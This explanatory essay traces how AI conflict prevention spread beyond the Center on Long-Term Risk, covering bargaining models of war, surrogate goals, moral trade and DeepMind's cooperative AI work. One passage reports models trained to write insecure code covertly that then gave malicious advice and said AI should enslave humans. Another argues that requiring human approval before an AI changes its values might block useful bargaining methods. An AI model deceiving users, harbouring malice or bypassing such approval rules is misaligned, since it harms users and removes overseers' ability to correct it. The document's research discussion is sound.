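# How AI conflict prevention became a priority outside suffering-focused organisations, and what that shows

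## What is AI conflict prevention, and why did suffering-focused researchers take it up first?

AI conflict prevention is work meant to stop advanced AI systems from fighting, carrying out threats, or doing great harm by failing to reach agreements. It concerns AI that negotiates, controls resources and makes binding commitments on behalf of a state, a company or itself, and that deals with other AI of the same kind. Most AI safety research starts from a different problem, alignment, which means building powerful systems that do what their operators want. Solving alignment would not be enough to prevent conflict, because two systems could each do what their operators want and still go to war with each other.

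Researchers whose main aim is to reduce extreme suffering argued early on for this work, especially Jesse Clifton and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small British charity. They also argued that people with other values should want to prevent AI conflict. Since 2020, an AI laboratory, a new foundation, a careers organisation and several funders have taken up related work. It is harder to tell whether they consider it a high priority by their own values or merely have no objection to it.

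### The values behind the work

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, describes two ways AI could matter for that future. It could cause human extinction, or it could change the path civilisation takes over the very long term.

Longtermists disagree about what is most at stake. On an upside-focused view, what matters most is whether a very good future comes about. A suffering-focused view, which writers on the long-run future also call downside-focused, gives special weight to preventing suffering. Moral theory does not fully determine which view someone holds. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally may still be upside-focused if she thinks the future could contain far more happiness than there is suffering to prevent.

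People with downside-focused views worry most about s-risks, or suffering risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who defined s-risks in 2016 as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni sorts them by origin. Incidental s-risks are side effects of pursuing some large-scale goal, agential ones come from intentional harm by powerful beings, and natural ones arise without any agent's involvement.

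Two neighbouring fields overlap with AI conflict prevention. Cooperative AI, much the broader of the two, is research on making AI systems better at solving cooperation problems among AI systems, people and institutions. It would include software that helps colleagues agree on a meeting time. Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise from many AI systems interacting, including accidents and collusion as well as conflict.

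### Why capable agents may fight

War destroys things, so there should be some division of the spoils that both sides prefer to fighting. Clever agents would therefore seem likely to avoid war, and the question of why they might still fight is called the inefficiency puzzle of war. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk build this inefficiency into their definition of costly conflict, which is an outcome that occurs even though all the agents would have preferred another.

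In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) calculates the expected value of war for two countries that dispute a territory. If the territory is worth *d*, a side that wins with probability *p* and suffers losses worth *c* from fighting can expect *pd* − *c*.

Suppose two AI systems dispute resources worth 100, each is equally likely to win a fight, and each would lose 15 by fighting. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 from a fight, so any split that gives each side between 35 and 65 is better for both than fighting. This range is 30 wide, which equals the combined losses that a deal avoids.

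If each system instead believes it would win 70% of the time, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from fighting and will accept nothing less. The two minimum demands add up to 110, so no split of 100 satisfies both. The systems cannot both be right about their chances, but even intelligent systems could make this mistake, since each may know things about its own strength that the other does not. Talking may not help, because a system that gets better offers when it looks strong has a reason to exaggerate.

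With these numbers, a deal remains possible until each side's confidence passes 65%. If the fight cost each side 20 or more, a deal would still be possible at 70%. This is consistent with a result Clifton reports from the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, that under certain assumptions about what the two sides know, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if the costs of war are large enough. This is limited comfort, because Clifton also expects the losses from failed bargaining to grow, perhaps massively, as the parties become more capable.

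In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon listed three reasons why rational states might fight: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that cannot be divided. Clifton sets the third aside, using an argument from Robert Powell. If two sides agree on the odds and trust the same war simulator, they can let a simulated war decide who takes everything. At even odds, each then expects 50 instead of 35, because neither suffers the losses of a real war.

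### Five causes of conflict

By March 2021 Clifton had published a list of five causes of conflict in a Center on Long-Term Risk overview of the group's work on interacting AI systems. The cause in the example above is uncertainty about strength or resolve, which can lead agents to overrate themselves and also to fight just to prove that they are willing to.

Two sides that agree on every number can still go to war if they can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the two systems have even odds today, but one is growing and will win 80% of fights next year. Its rival would then expect only 20 − 15 = 5 from fighting, so the growing system could reopen any earlier deal and push the rival down to 5. The rival can expect 35 if it fights today. The growing system would promise to leave it 40, but if nothing enforces that promise, the rival does better to attack now. Clifton's historical example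 is the Peloponnesian War, which historians have attributed to Sparta's need to pre-empt the rise of Athens.

Agents may also misread each other's actions. Cooperation between parties who meet repeatedly often depends on the threat of punishment, and if they can't observe each other's actions reliably, one may punish a betrayal that never happened. Clifton gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

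Incompatible commitments can also cause conflict, even when neither side misjudges the other's strength. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes an AI version, in which two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because verification takes time, each learns what the other has done only after making its own commitment, and the result is a fight that neither wanted.

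There is some experimental evidence for this cause, though only from small games. Stastny and colleagues, whose working paper Clifton summarises, tested learning algorithms that cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. They tested them on Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different concerts. To imitate AI systems from different developers, the researchers paired policies from separate training runs. With an algorithm called LOLA, both players in these pairs often did worse than they could have in Bach or Stravinsky, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A game about concerts is very different from a negotiation over territory, but the result is evidence that agents that have learned to cooperate with one partner may not cooperate with others.

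The last cause on the list is a lack of motive to reach agreement, or a wish to harm. Clifton draws here on research into the evolution of spite. Creatures may come to value hurting others because it punishes those who deviate from what they want, signals that they will make sacrifices to win, improves their relative position, or helps their group against outsiders. He suspects that some ways of training AI could create similar pressures, especially those in which many agents learn by competing with one another.

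A wish to harm could result from failed alignment. The other four causes could lead to catastrophe even between systems that serve their operators well. This is the main argument for treating conflict as a problem in its own right, though it concerns what could happen, not how often. Clifton thinks the causes make catastrophic conflict more likely than many longtermists appreciate. He grants that "some very smart people disagree", and for the rest of the overview he assumes that the risk is high enough to deserve longtermists' concern.

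### How a suffering-focused group came to work on conflict

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Its parent organisation was the Effective Altruism Foundation, which had once coordinated the movement in the German-speaking countries. The foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) calls the institute "our research project". In March 2020 the institute took its present name and the foundation stopped using its own brand. By then the staff had moved to London and hired Clifton as research director. CLR became an independent charity at the end of 2021.

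The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the staff put their focus on suffering in the tagline and mission statement but kept it out of the name, because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word "suffering" with direct charity or activism. A neutral name worked better with them, which has some bearing on the later search for allies. In the Center's *About us*, the staff still say their primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, and that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. They also explicitly commit to pluralism about values and to cooperation.

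Suffering-focused researchers took up conflict because threats can give a powerful agent a reason to create suffering on purpose. They consider such futures much worse than human extinction, which an AI indifferent to humanity might cause in pursuit of something else. An upside-focused longtermist would see extinction as close to the worst possible outcome, since the good future is lost. A threat works by endangering something its target cares about, so an agent that wants something from a party who cares about the welfare of sentient beings has reason to threaten that welfare. If the target gives in, nobody needs to carry out the threat. But if the target has committed itself never to give in, and the threatener has committed itself to follow through, the harm happens even though it benefits neither of them.

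Clifton also warns in the 2020 agenda that failures of cooperation among powerful agents representing human values may be particularly harmful when they involve threats. By 2021 CLR counted several agential s-risks among the largest s-risks in expectation. Clifton wrote that conflict and preferences that lead to it seemed to be among the most plausible causes of astronomical amounts of suffering. He gave no numbers for this comparison, which depends partly on how few other routes to deliberately caused suffering on that scale anyone has been able to describe.

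### The research agenda of January 2020

The agenda first appeared under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, shortly before the rebrand. Its aim is to find technical and governance measures that would keep transformative AI systems out of catastrophic conflict. Transformative AI means AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clifton expected AI to change the nature of strategic interaction because AI systems may be able to make more credible commitments than people can, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another in detail.

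A section on strategy and governance covers the world in which such systems might arrive. Clifton notes that scholars of international relations have long argued over which distributions of power are most peaceful, though he grants that the natural first guess is a single dominant AI, which would have nobody left to fight. The section on credibility covers when one agent has reason to believe another's promises and threats, including when the agents are programs that can read each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two such programs can sustain cooperation even in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma if each cooperates exactly when the other's code is identical to its own.

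The section on peaceful bargaining contains the agenda's most unusual proposal, surrogate goals, which Clifton credits to Tobias Baumann. In Clifton's example, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. To avoid the larger loss, the target adopts an additional goal that it does not really value, such as keeping a harmless button unpressed, and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. A rational threatener will then threaten to press the button instead. The target bargains as before, but if talks fail, the threatener presses the button and the target avoids the loss of 10. The scheme works only if the target can make its new goal credible.

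Three further sections cover experiments with existing machine-learning systems, the behaviour of people who supervise or use AI in negotiations, and open problems in the theory of rational choice. Clifton also warns that the research itself might make threats more effective and more common by improving knowledge of how to make commitments credible. He notes the argument that some applications of formal models of rationality to Cold War strategy did harm.

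### Who else should care

In the 2021 overview, Clifton wrote that making powerful systems more cooperative is "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". He also judged that efforts to prevent catastrophic conflict are "more clearly important by downside-focused lights" than by the values that most longtermists hold.

The two claims are compatible, because nearly everyone can have some reason to want a thing done even if only a few have reason to put it first. They also have different subjects, cooperativeness in general and catastrophic conflict in particular. As evidence that people with other priorities care, Clifton pointed to agendas such as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which researchers at DeepMind led. He said these agendas show that the safety of multi-agent systems matters on upside-focused views, but that field is broader than the one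 where CLR sees the greatest risks.

He gives three reasons why even someone with no special concern for suffering should want less conflict. A war between AI systems could itself be an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity or its prospects. Conflict could also make other existential catastrophes more likely. And it could waste so many resources that civilisation, even if it survives, achieves far less than it might have. Each reason gives an upside-focused longtermist a motive to prevent conflict, but none shows that the next researcher or dollar should go to conflict prevention ahead of alignment, which the same person could support for much the same reasons.

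Clifton argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it while also getting everything else we want from AI, and that very few people were working on it in 2021. But he acknowledges that the best way to reduce conflict may be general work on alignment or cooperation, and that making AI peaceful after alignment has failed may be harder than preventing the failure. He defends the work largely for what people would learn from trying it, a modest and reasonable claim for a field that hardly existed.

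### What CLR works on in 2026

Clifton, who wrote the founding agenda, led CLR until January 2025. He explains in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) that he had become convinced we are clueless about whether interventions against s-risks reduce or increase expected suffering. The other members of the conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not. Clifton also thinks it plausible that the same doubt applies to attempts to improve total welfare generally. He moved part of his time to the grantmaker Polaris Ventures. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously but kept the mission.

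They also turned the group towards experiments. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) wrote that the main task for the year was to build expertise and form working relationships with the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. Taylor left that August. Most of CLR's research now falls under two agendas, model personas and safe Pareto improvements.

A persona in this sense is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a language model's behaviour. Interest in personas grew out of a finding that staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) contributed to, and that CLR's *Research overview* lists among its outputs. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In some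 models, up to half of the responses were like this. CLR researchers want to know how such malicious traits emerge and how to steer training away from them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is only partly about conflict prevention. It covers spite, which is one of the causes of conflict on Clifton's list and would make a system more likely to fight and to carry out threats. But it also deliberately extends the scope of earlier experimental work, which concentrated on suffering that results from conflict, to include motives for causing suffering outside any conflict, such as sadism. The argument made to outsiders has also changed. The Center's *A Case for Model Persona Research* recommends the work on the grounds that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk.

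Safe Pareto improvements are much closer to the original programme. Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea as a formal treatment of surrogate goals. DiGiovanni describes one as a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two systems that each demand 60% of what they are dividing might keep those demands but agree in advance to honour the result of a simulated war if talks fail. They don't have to agree on what split is fair, and neither gives up bargaining power.

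DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI will probably adopt such methods without help, but he worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. That sounds prudent, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a war that had killed everyone who could approve one. CLR therefore tests current models for commitments that would rule out these methods, studies when agents would have reason to agree to them, and is preparing a proposal for AI companies.

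The balance between the two agendas is uneven. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* still described the organisation's research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation. Its *Summer Update 2026* reports that "very limited capacity" is holding back work on safe Pareto improvements, and that the persona researchers have decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. Of the eight research fellows who started in June 2026, six joined the persona agenda, one took up safe Pareto improvements, and one is working on broader strategy for reducing s-risks.

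## What would show that people with other values endorse the priority?

People may think only that AI conflict would be bad, that some work to prevent it is also worth funding, or that this work is, by their own values, among the best uses of the next dollar or person. Only people who hold the third view endorse AI conflict prevention as a priority.

People can agree that conflict would be bad without making its prevention a priority. In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020), the suffering-focused researcher who proposed surrogate goals, looks for aims that longtermists of all kinds could share. He calls large-scale conflict "a serious danger from any plausible longtermist perspective" and lists four aims: better values, compromise instead of conflict, careful thought about the future, and a better political system. He doesn't rank them, and he leaves open how much anyone can do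 about some of them, so a longtermist could accept the whole list and still give all her money to preventing extinction.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill go further in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), at least about threats. They argue that carried-out threats would greatly reduce the value of the future on most of the moral views they consider, and that people should try hard to prevent them "even if doing so is itself costly". On that view, the work is worth funding, but they say they haven't looked into the issue in any depth, and they don't compare it here with other things a longtermist could fund.

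Even a large grant may not show that the funder endorses the priority. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1 million over two years for the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they shared the aim of preventing suffering but felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's work to date. They thought speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive if people communicated it carelessly.

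Endorsing a priority requires comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose a donor expects another $1 million to do 10 units of good if she spends it on alignment and 4 if she spends it on conflict prevention. She would be glad to see someone else pay for conflict prevention, but if she paid for it herself, she would give up more than half the good she could have done.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*, Clifton and his colleagues give two conditions that must hold for technical work on conflict to be useful in its own right. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can.) First, advanced systems must sometimes fail to avoid conflict even though it is destructive. Second, either alignment must not be enough to prevent the conflict, or researchers must be able to reduce conflict even between systems they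 have failed to align. Someone who expects aligned systems to settle their disputes could therefore fear an AI war and still put all their effort into alignment.

They expect people to disagree mainly about quantities, such as how likely and how large the conflicts would be, and how much good the work does compared with alignment work. So longtermists could easily agree with CLR about the danger but disagree about how much priority to give it.

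### How uptake can happen without endorsement

The simplest possibility is that a suffering-focused donor funds the work, as one did for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Many researchers will take a grant for work they find interesting and worthwhile, even if they don't think it is the best use of the money. In that case, the work exists because the donor ranks it highly, and the researchers themselves could rank it almost anywhere.

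The adopters may also have their own motives. A researcher may want to prevent human extinction, a government may want to keep automated weapons from starting a war, and a company may want its software to work reliably with other companies' software. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an agenda that Clifton cited in the 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk overview, has its motive in its title.

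*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes a utilitarian and a Hindu who campaign together for vegetarianism for very different reasons. Ord notes that the philosopher John Rawls called this sort of instrumental agreement a *modus vivendi*, as opposed to an overlapping consensus, in which people collaborate "for the right reasons". Someone who ranks conflict prevention near the top because she fears that an AI war would kill everyone still endorses the priority, even though her reason differs from that of suffering-focused organisations. Paying for reliability does not show that the software company endorses it, because the company would do so even if it thought catastrophic conflict impossible.

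A third possibility is that people have taken up different work under a similar name. Clifton and his colleagues describe cooperative AI as helping agents cooperate better without changing their preferences. But AI conflict prevention also includes work on preferences, such as keeping spite from developing during training. An organisation could fund a great deal of cooperative AI and none of this work on preferences, so a count of cooperative AI papers or grants will overstate interest in AI conflict prevention.

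Finally, the support may be a cheap concession to people with other values. Ord's theory of moral trade explains why someone might make one.

### Moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better.

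Anyone who has lunch with Paul will see that he doesn't eat meat, but he has not changed his mind about animals and would have no moral reason to continue avoiding it if Victoria stopped giving. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities working on poverty, so she already thought the cause worth some money, but she would not have given 1% of her income for its sake alone. If poverty reduction stands in for AI conflict prevention, Victoria is like a longtermist who sincerely supports the work but doesn't make it a priority.

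Such trades don't need an explicit bargain. *Doing good together*, a guide to coordination from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a choice between two projects. By your values, project A is worth 10 units and project B is worth 11. Other people in your community value A at 30 and B at 10. The advice is often to choose A, because you lose 1 unit and the others gain 20. You could ask for something in return, but 80,000 Hours suggests that it is usually better to choose A without asking and earn the goodwill.

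Concessions are hard to detect because there may be no agreement to find. An observer who sees you working on A will naturally suppose that you prefer it, even if you rank B higher by your own values. But that inference is sometimes right. 80,000 Hours argues that if thoughtful people value A much more than you do, you should suspect that you have undervalued it. Someone persuaded by that argument has begun to move towards endorsing A.

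Suffering-focused groups have made concessions too. As an experiment in cooperation across the movement, the Effective Altruism Foundation adopted communication guidelines that encouraged authors to include some of the best arguments against the positions they were discussing. Authors could do this without giving up those positions.

People who trade like this face what Ord calls the problem of counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, or she gets nothing from the trade. This is hard to check, and Ord points out that even Paul can't be sure what he would have done. An observer of AI conflict prevention also needs to know what would have happened without the trade. If an organisation would have done the work without the donor or the goodwill, that is evidence of what its own staff value.

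### How much the evidence should change an observer's mind

Under Bayes' rule, how far new evidence should shift a belief depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Nobody has measured these probabilities for this question, so all the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that longtermists with other views endorse the priority. She thinks uptake is 80% likely if they do and 60% likely if they don't, since it could also come from a suffering-focused donor, another motive, a broad label or a concession. Out of 100 communities that fit this description, 30 would endorse the priority, and 24 of those would show uptake. Of the 70 that don't endorse it, 42 would also show uptake. Only 24 of the 66 communities with uptake, or about 36%, would endorse the priority, so seeing uptake would raise her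 probability by only about six percentage points.

A published list of priorities would be much better evidence of whether people with other values endorse this one, provided it came from people whose income does not depend on a donor with a stake in the answer.

Suppose 30 of 100 communities endorse the priority, and a community is 60% likely to publish such a ranking if it endorses the priority and 10% likely if it doesn't. Then 18 of the 30 endorsing communities and 7 of the other 70 would publish one, so 72% of the communities that publish one (18 of 25) would endorse the priority.

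Uptake is stronger evidence of endorsement when an organisation has no suffering-focused donors and spends unrestricted money on work specifically to prevent AI conflict. Few organisations would do this even if they endorsed the priority, but even fewer would do it if they didn't.

| Evidence | Probability if they endorse the priority | Probability if they don't | Estimate after starting at 30% |
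|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake of any kind | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Unrestricted money spent specifically on AI conflict, with no suffering-focused donor | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Unpaid public ranking | 60% | 10% | 72% |

With these numbers, it would take seven independent cases of ordinary uptake to make an observer more confident than one ranking would. Independent cases are rare in a small field. If one donor funds five organisations, their existence is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

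Finding no ranking is evidence against endorsement. On the same assumptions, 12 of the 30 endorsing communities and 63 of the other 70 publish no ranking. An observer who searches thoroughly and finds none should therefore lower her estimate from 30% to 16%. She should lower it less if the people concerned rarely publish rankings of anything.

### Why low spending need not mean rejection

Low spending, on the other hand, doesn't prove that people don't value the work. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each be willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob is going to fill it, she has reason to give nothing and support something else. Someone looking only at her donations might then conclude that she doesn't care about the charity, although she would have filled the whole gap herself.

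GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had just faced a similar problem. A donor had privately told its staff of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, one of GiveWell's top charities. The staff thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million and expected the donor's gift and other funding to bring it to that total, so they could have recommended little or no further giving. They compromised on a target of $6.8 million, partly so that donors would still have reason to share their plans.

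If a suffering-focused donor has already paid for the best projects in AI conflict prevention, an upside-focused donor may sincerely say that her next dollar should go elsewhere. She doesn't endorse the priority at the current level of funding, but she might if the other donor left, so it is worth asking her about both situations.

Jeff Kaufman describes a related effect in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014). A gift to a charity can free the money of other donors who would have supported it. This does no harm if those donors share the giver's values, but donors with very different views may spend the freed money on things the giver doesn't value. A suffering-focused donor who funds conflict research could therefore free upside-focused donors to fund work on extinction instead. It would then look as if only suffering-focused people were willing to fund conflict research.

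Suppose low spending is 90% likely if longtermists of other views don't endorse the priority and, because of effects like these, still 70% likely if they do. Seeing low spending would then lower the observer's estimate of the probability of endorsement from 30% to 25%, about as small a change as ordinary uptake produced in the other direction.

The number of people doing the work is also a poor guide to whether they consider it a priority, because people specialise. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who thinks risks from AI are more pressing than pandemics but has a background in medicine. She may do more good by working on pandemics and leaving AI to others. Her job would then reflect what she is good at compared with the rest of her community, rather than how she ranks the two problems.

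Lukas Gloor, a former CLR researcher, argues that alignment researchers, especially those who like to think about the big picture, may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks. The people who first worked on s-risks chose the subject because of their values, so there was no particular reason to expect them to have the most suitable skills. Many of the most promising interventions depend on understanding how advanced AI systems reason and how developers train them, and alignment researchers know more about both.

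Gloor thinks longtermists should put together a set of projects that reflects the range of values among them, and that each person should consider where she can contribute most. He does not ask these researchers to become suffering-focused. Whether a given researcher should take part depends partly on how much s-risks matter on her moral views, but also on three considerations that are not about her values: what else she could be doing, whether the work is feasible, and whether she agrees that she has the advantage. An alignment researcher could accept Gloor's argument and spend years on s-risks while still giving her own savings to preventing extinction. A suffering-focused donor with no technical training could pay for s-risk research and never carry it out herself.

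## What did DeepMind's cooperative AI researchers set out to do, and why?

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did not need a suffering-focused donor to pay them, so DeepMind is a good place to look for people who took up related work for their own reasons. Seven of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* worked there. The eighth, first-named author Allan Dafoe, was then directing the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and later moved to DeepMind.

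DeepMind's researchers had a first draft of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" in August 2019, five months before CLR published its research agenda, so the project did not begin as a response to that agenda. They finished the current version in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

### What counts as a cooperation problem

Dafoe and his co-authors are interested in any situation where agents could make themselves jointly better off but can't easily do so. The agents may be people, machines, companies or states, and the stakes may be small. A self-driving car crossing several lanes of busy traffic needs another car to make room, and the second car will do so only if it can rely on the first to keep moving. The problem is harder for governments preparing for a pandemic. They would all gain from an agreement to share supplies, but each will be under great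 pressure to break it once the crisis comes.

In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. DeepMind's cooperative AI researchers think real life contains few such situations. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest.

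Machine learning had nevertheless won much of its fame with chess, Go and poker. To measure this bias, the researchers sorted papers by keyword and counted citations. When papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) cited work on interacting agents, about 10–15% of those citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The sorting was rough, and most of the machine learning citations went to other work, but the numbers suggest that the field paid more attention to pure conflict than neighbouring fields did.

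*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also separates its subject from alignment. Alignment is a "vertical" problem, in which a person gives the orders and the machine's goals should match hers. Cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems between two or more parties whose wishes all count. It takes their fundamental preferences as given, which leaves out CLR's work on spite and other malicious motives.

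### Four capabilities

Most of the paper describes what AI would need in order to cooperate, or to help people cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Suppose two researchers must each choose a topic. One prefers topic C and would like to collaborate. The other is happy with any topic as long as they work together. If she doesn't know her colleague's preference, she may choose topic D, and both lose the collaboration. An AI system that could infer preferences from behaviour would avoid this mistake. Inferring them would be harder in a negotiation, where people have reason to misrepresent what they want.

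Two sides that know what each other wants may still need to communicate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who settles for a hare. Talking solves this problem, because a hunter who says she will hunt the stag, and expects her partner to believe her, does best by hunting it. Talking helps less in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, because a driver can pretend not to have heard. Slow communication can also be dangerous. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments installed the Moscow–Washington hotline afterwards.

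Understanding and talk can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get nothing. If only one defects, she gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Whatever the other player does, each gains 0.5 by defecting, so both defect and get nothing. Suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate.

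Conditional commitments are usually hard to make alone, but they can be very powerful. Some American states have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. If enough of them sign, they will replace the present system without amending the Constitution. DeepMind's researchers hope that automated contracts and secure hardware will let AI agents make much more elaborate promises.

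This part of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* rests on the same theory as Clifton's agenda. Dafoe and his co-authors cite Fearon and Powell for the view that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of problems with information or commitment. They also cite Tennenholtz's work on programs that read each other's source code.

Institutions are the rules of the game, from informal norms and reputation scores to courts, auctions and voting systems. Fearon, who spoke at the 2020 workshop, conjectured that changing the game is harder and more important than playing it well. The researchers suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and leave its design to AI. They add that people may value democratic procedures partly for being simple and transparent, and that an institution designed by AI might be neither.

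### Why start now?

The work is urgent, according to the 2020 paper, because cooperation depends on habits and standards that are hard to change later. If companies deploy many AI agents with poor conventions for dealing with one another, everyone may be stuck with those conventions.

In May 2021, Dafoe and three of his co-authors, with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, put the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". The Living Library's *Cooperative AI* reprints the opening, which is about everyday technology. AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people but have little understanding of them, and self-driving cars are still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. The six authors blame these shortcomings on "methodological individualism" in AI research. According to the University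 of Waterloo, where Kate Larson works, they want more research on cooperative games, norms and social tools, and collaboration between AI researchers and psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists. A reader could agree with all of this without having thought about the long-run future.

Dafoe, by then DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, gave much larger reasons in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument starts with great-power politics and the causes of peace, which he had studied earlier in his career.

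Even if researchers solved alignment completely, the great powers could each build powerful AI that serves their own interests against the others'. Great-power conflict has been one of the main sources of harm in history, and Dafoe counts near misses as part of that harm. He thinks the nuclear gambles of American and Soviet leaders arguably caused more expected harm to humanity than the world wars did. If there was a one in ten chance of a war that would have killed a billion people, for example, the expected toll was 100 million deaths, even though the war never happened.

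If researchers instead solved only 90% of alignment, AI systems would do what people want within certain limits, but nobody could trust them beyond those limits. A world that could coordinate would keep its AI within them. For this reason Dafoe calls global coordination "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for things to go well. He admits the claim is strong. A well-coordinated world could still misjudge where the limits are, or agree on something terrible.

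He is also concerned about disasters that nobody intends. In the flash crash of 2010, automated traders reacted to one another and wiped out trillions of dollars on paper before emergency rules stopped the trading and allowed people to reverse it. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI, worries about a "flash escalation" between automated forces, where no equivalent of a stock exchange could suspend the fighting and cancel the losses.

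Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that an agent that can't cooperate is bad at its job, so companies will build cooperative AI anyway. Dafoe agrees that the market will supply some of this skill, but he bets that extra work now will make it arrive earlier, relative to how powerful the systems are. For example, the market might produce good enough cooperators in five years, and early research might produce them in three. Those two years would matter a great deal if governments handed over important military decisions to AI in year four, but very little if they did so in year six. They would also matter little if very capable AI will become good enough at cooperation to solve global coordination problems without special effort, which Dafoe calls the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis.

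### Skill, not niceness

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a cooperative disposition is different from cooperative skill, so today's chatbots can be polite and helpful without being good at cooperating. If he sends an AI to negotiate for him, he wants it to represent him faithfully rather than be nice to the other side. The important skill is the ability of two faithful representatives to find a deal that is good for both of the people they serve.

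AI might find such deals in ways that people can't. Dafoe imagines two negotiators each putting an AI delegate into a sealed box. Only a proposed deal, or a statement that there is none, can come out. Inside, the delegates can reveal secrets that would weaken their own side if leaked. This could reduce the uncertainty about strength and resolve that Clifton lists as a cause of war, although a delegate might still exaggerate.

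Commitment is harder, and Dafoe thinks the best idea so far comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Two rival AI systems would jointly build a third, each checking that the new system has no hidden bias towards the other, and then hand over decisions to it. Dafoe says people shouldn't count on this working.

### How better cooperation could do harm

By definition, cooperation benefits the agents who take part, but it may harm everyone else. Companies that fix prices are cooperating, and so are students who share answers in an exam. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of reputation systems on the dark web, which help criminals trust each other.

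In the interview, Wiblin said that people had become much better at cooperating with one another over the industrial era. But some argue that everything humans have gained is outweighed by the suffering of factory-farmed animals such as pigs and cows, which had no part in that cooperation. Dafoe accepted the example and added that humans could end up in a similar position if AI systems can bargain with one another much faster and better than they can with people.

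Dafoe still thinks broad gains in cooperative skill are probably good, and he compares them to trade. If two countries start trading, someone who used to do business with one of them may lose. But each country then looks for the role that suits it best, and Dafoe thinks this eventually benefits nearly everyone. He likewise expects more skilful cooperation to produce more joint gains than harms.

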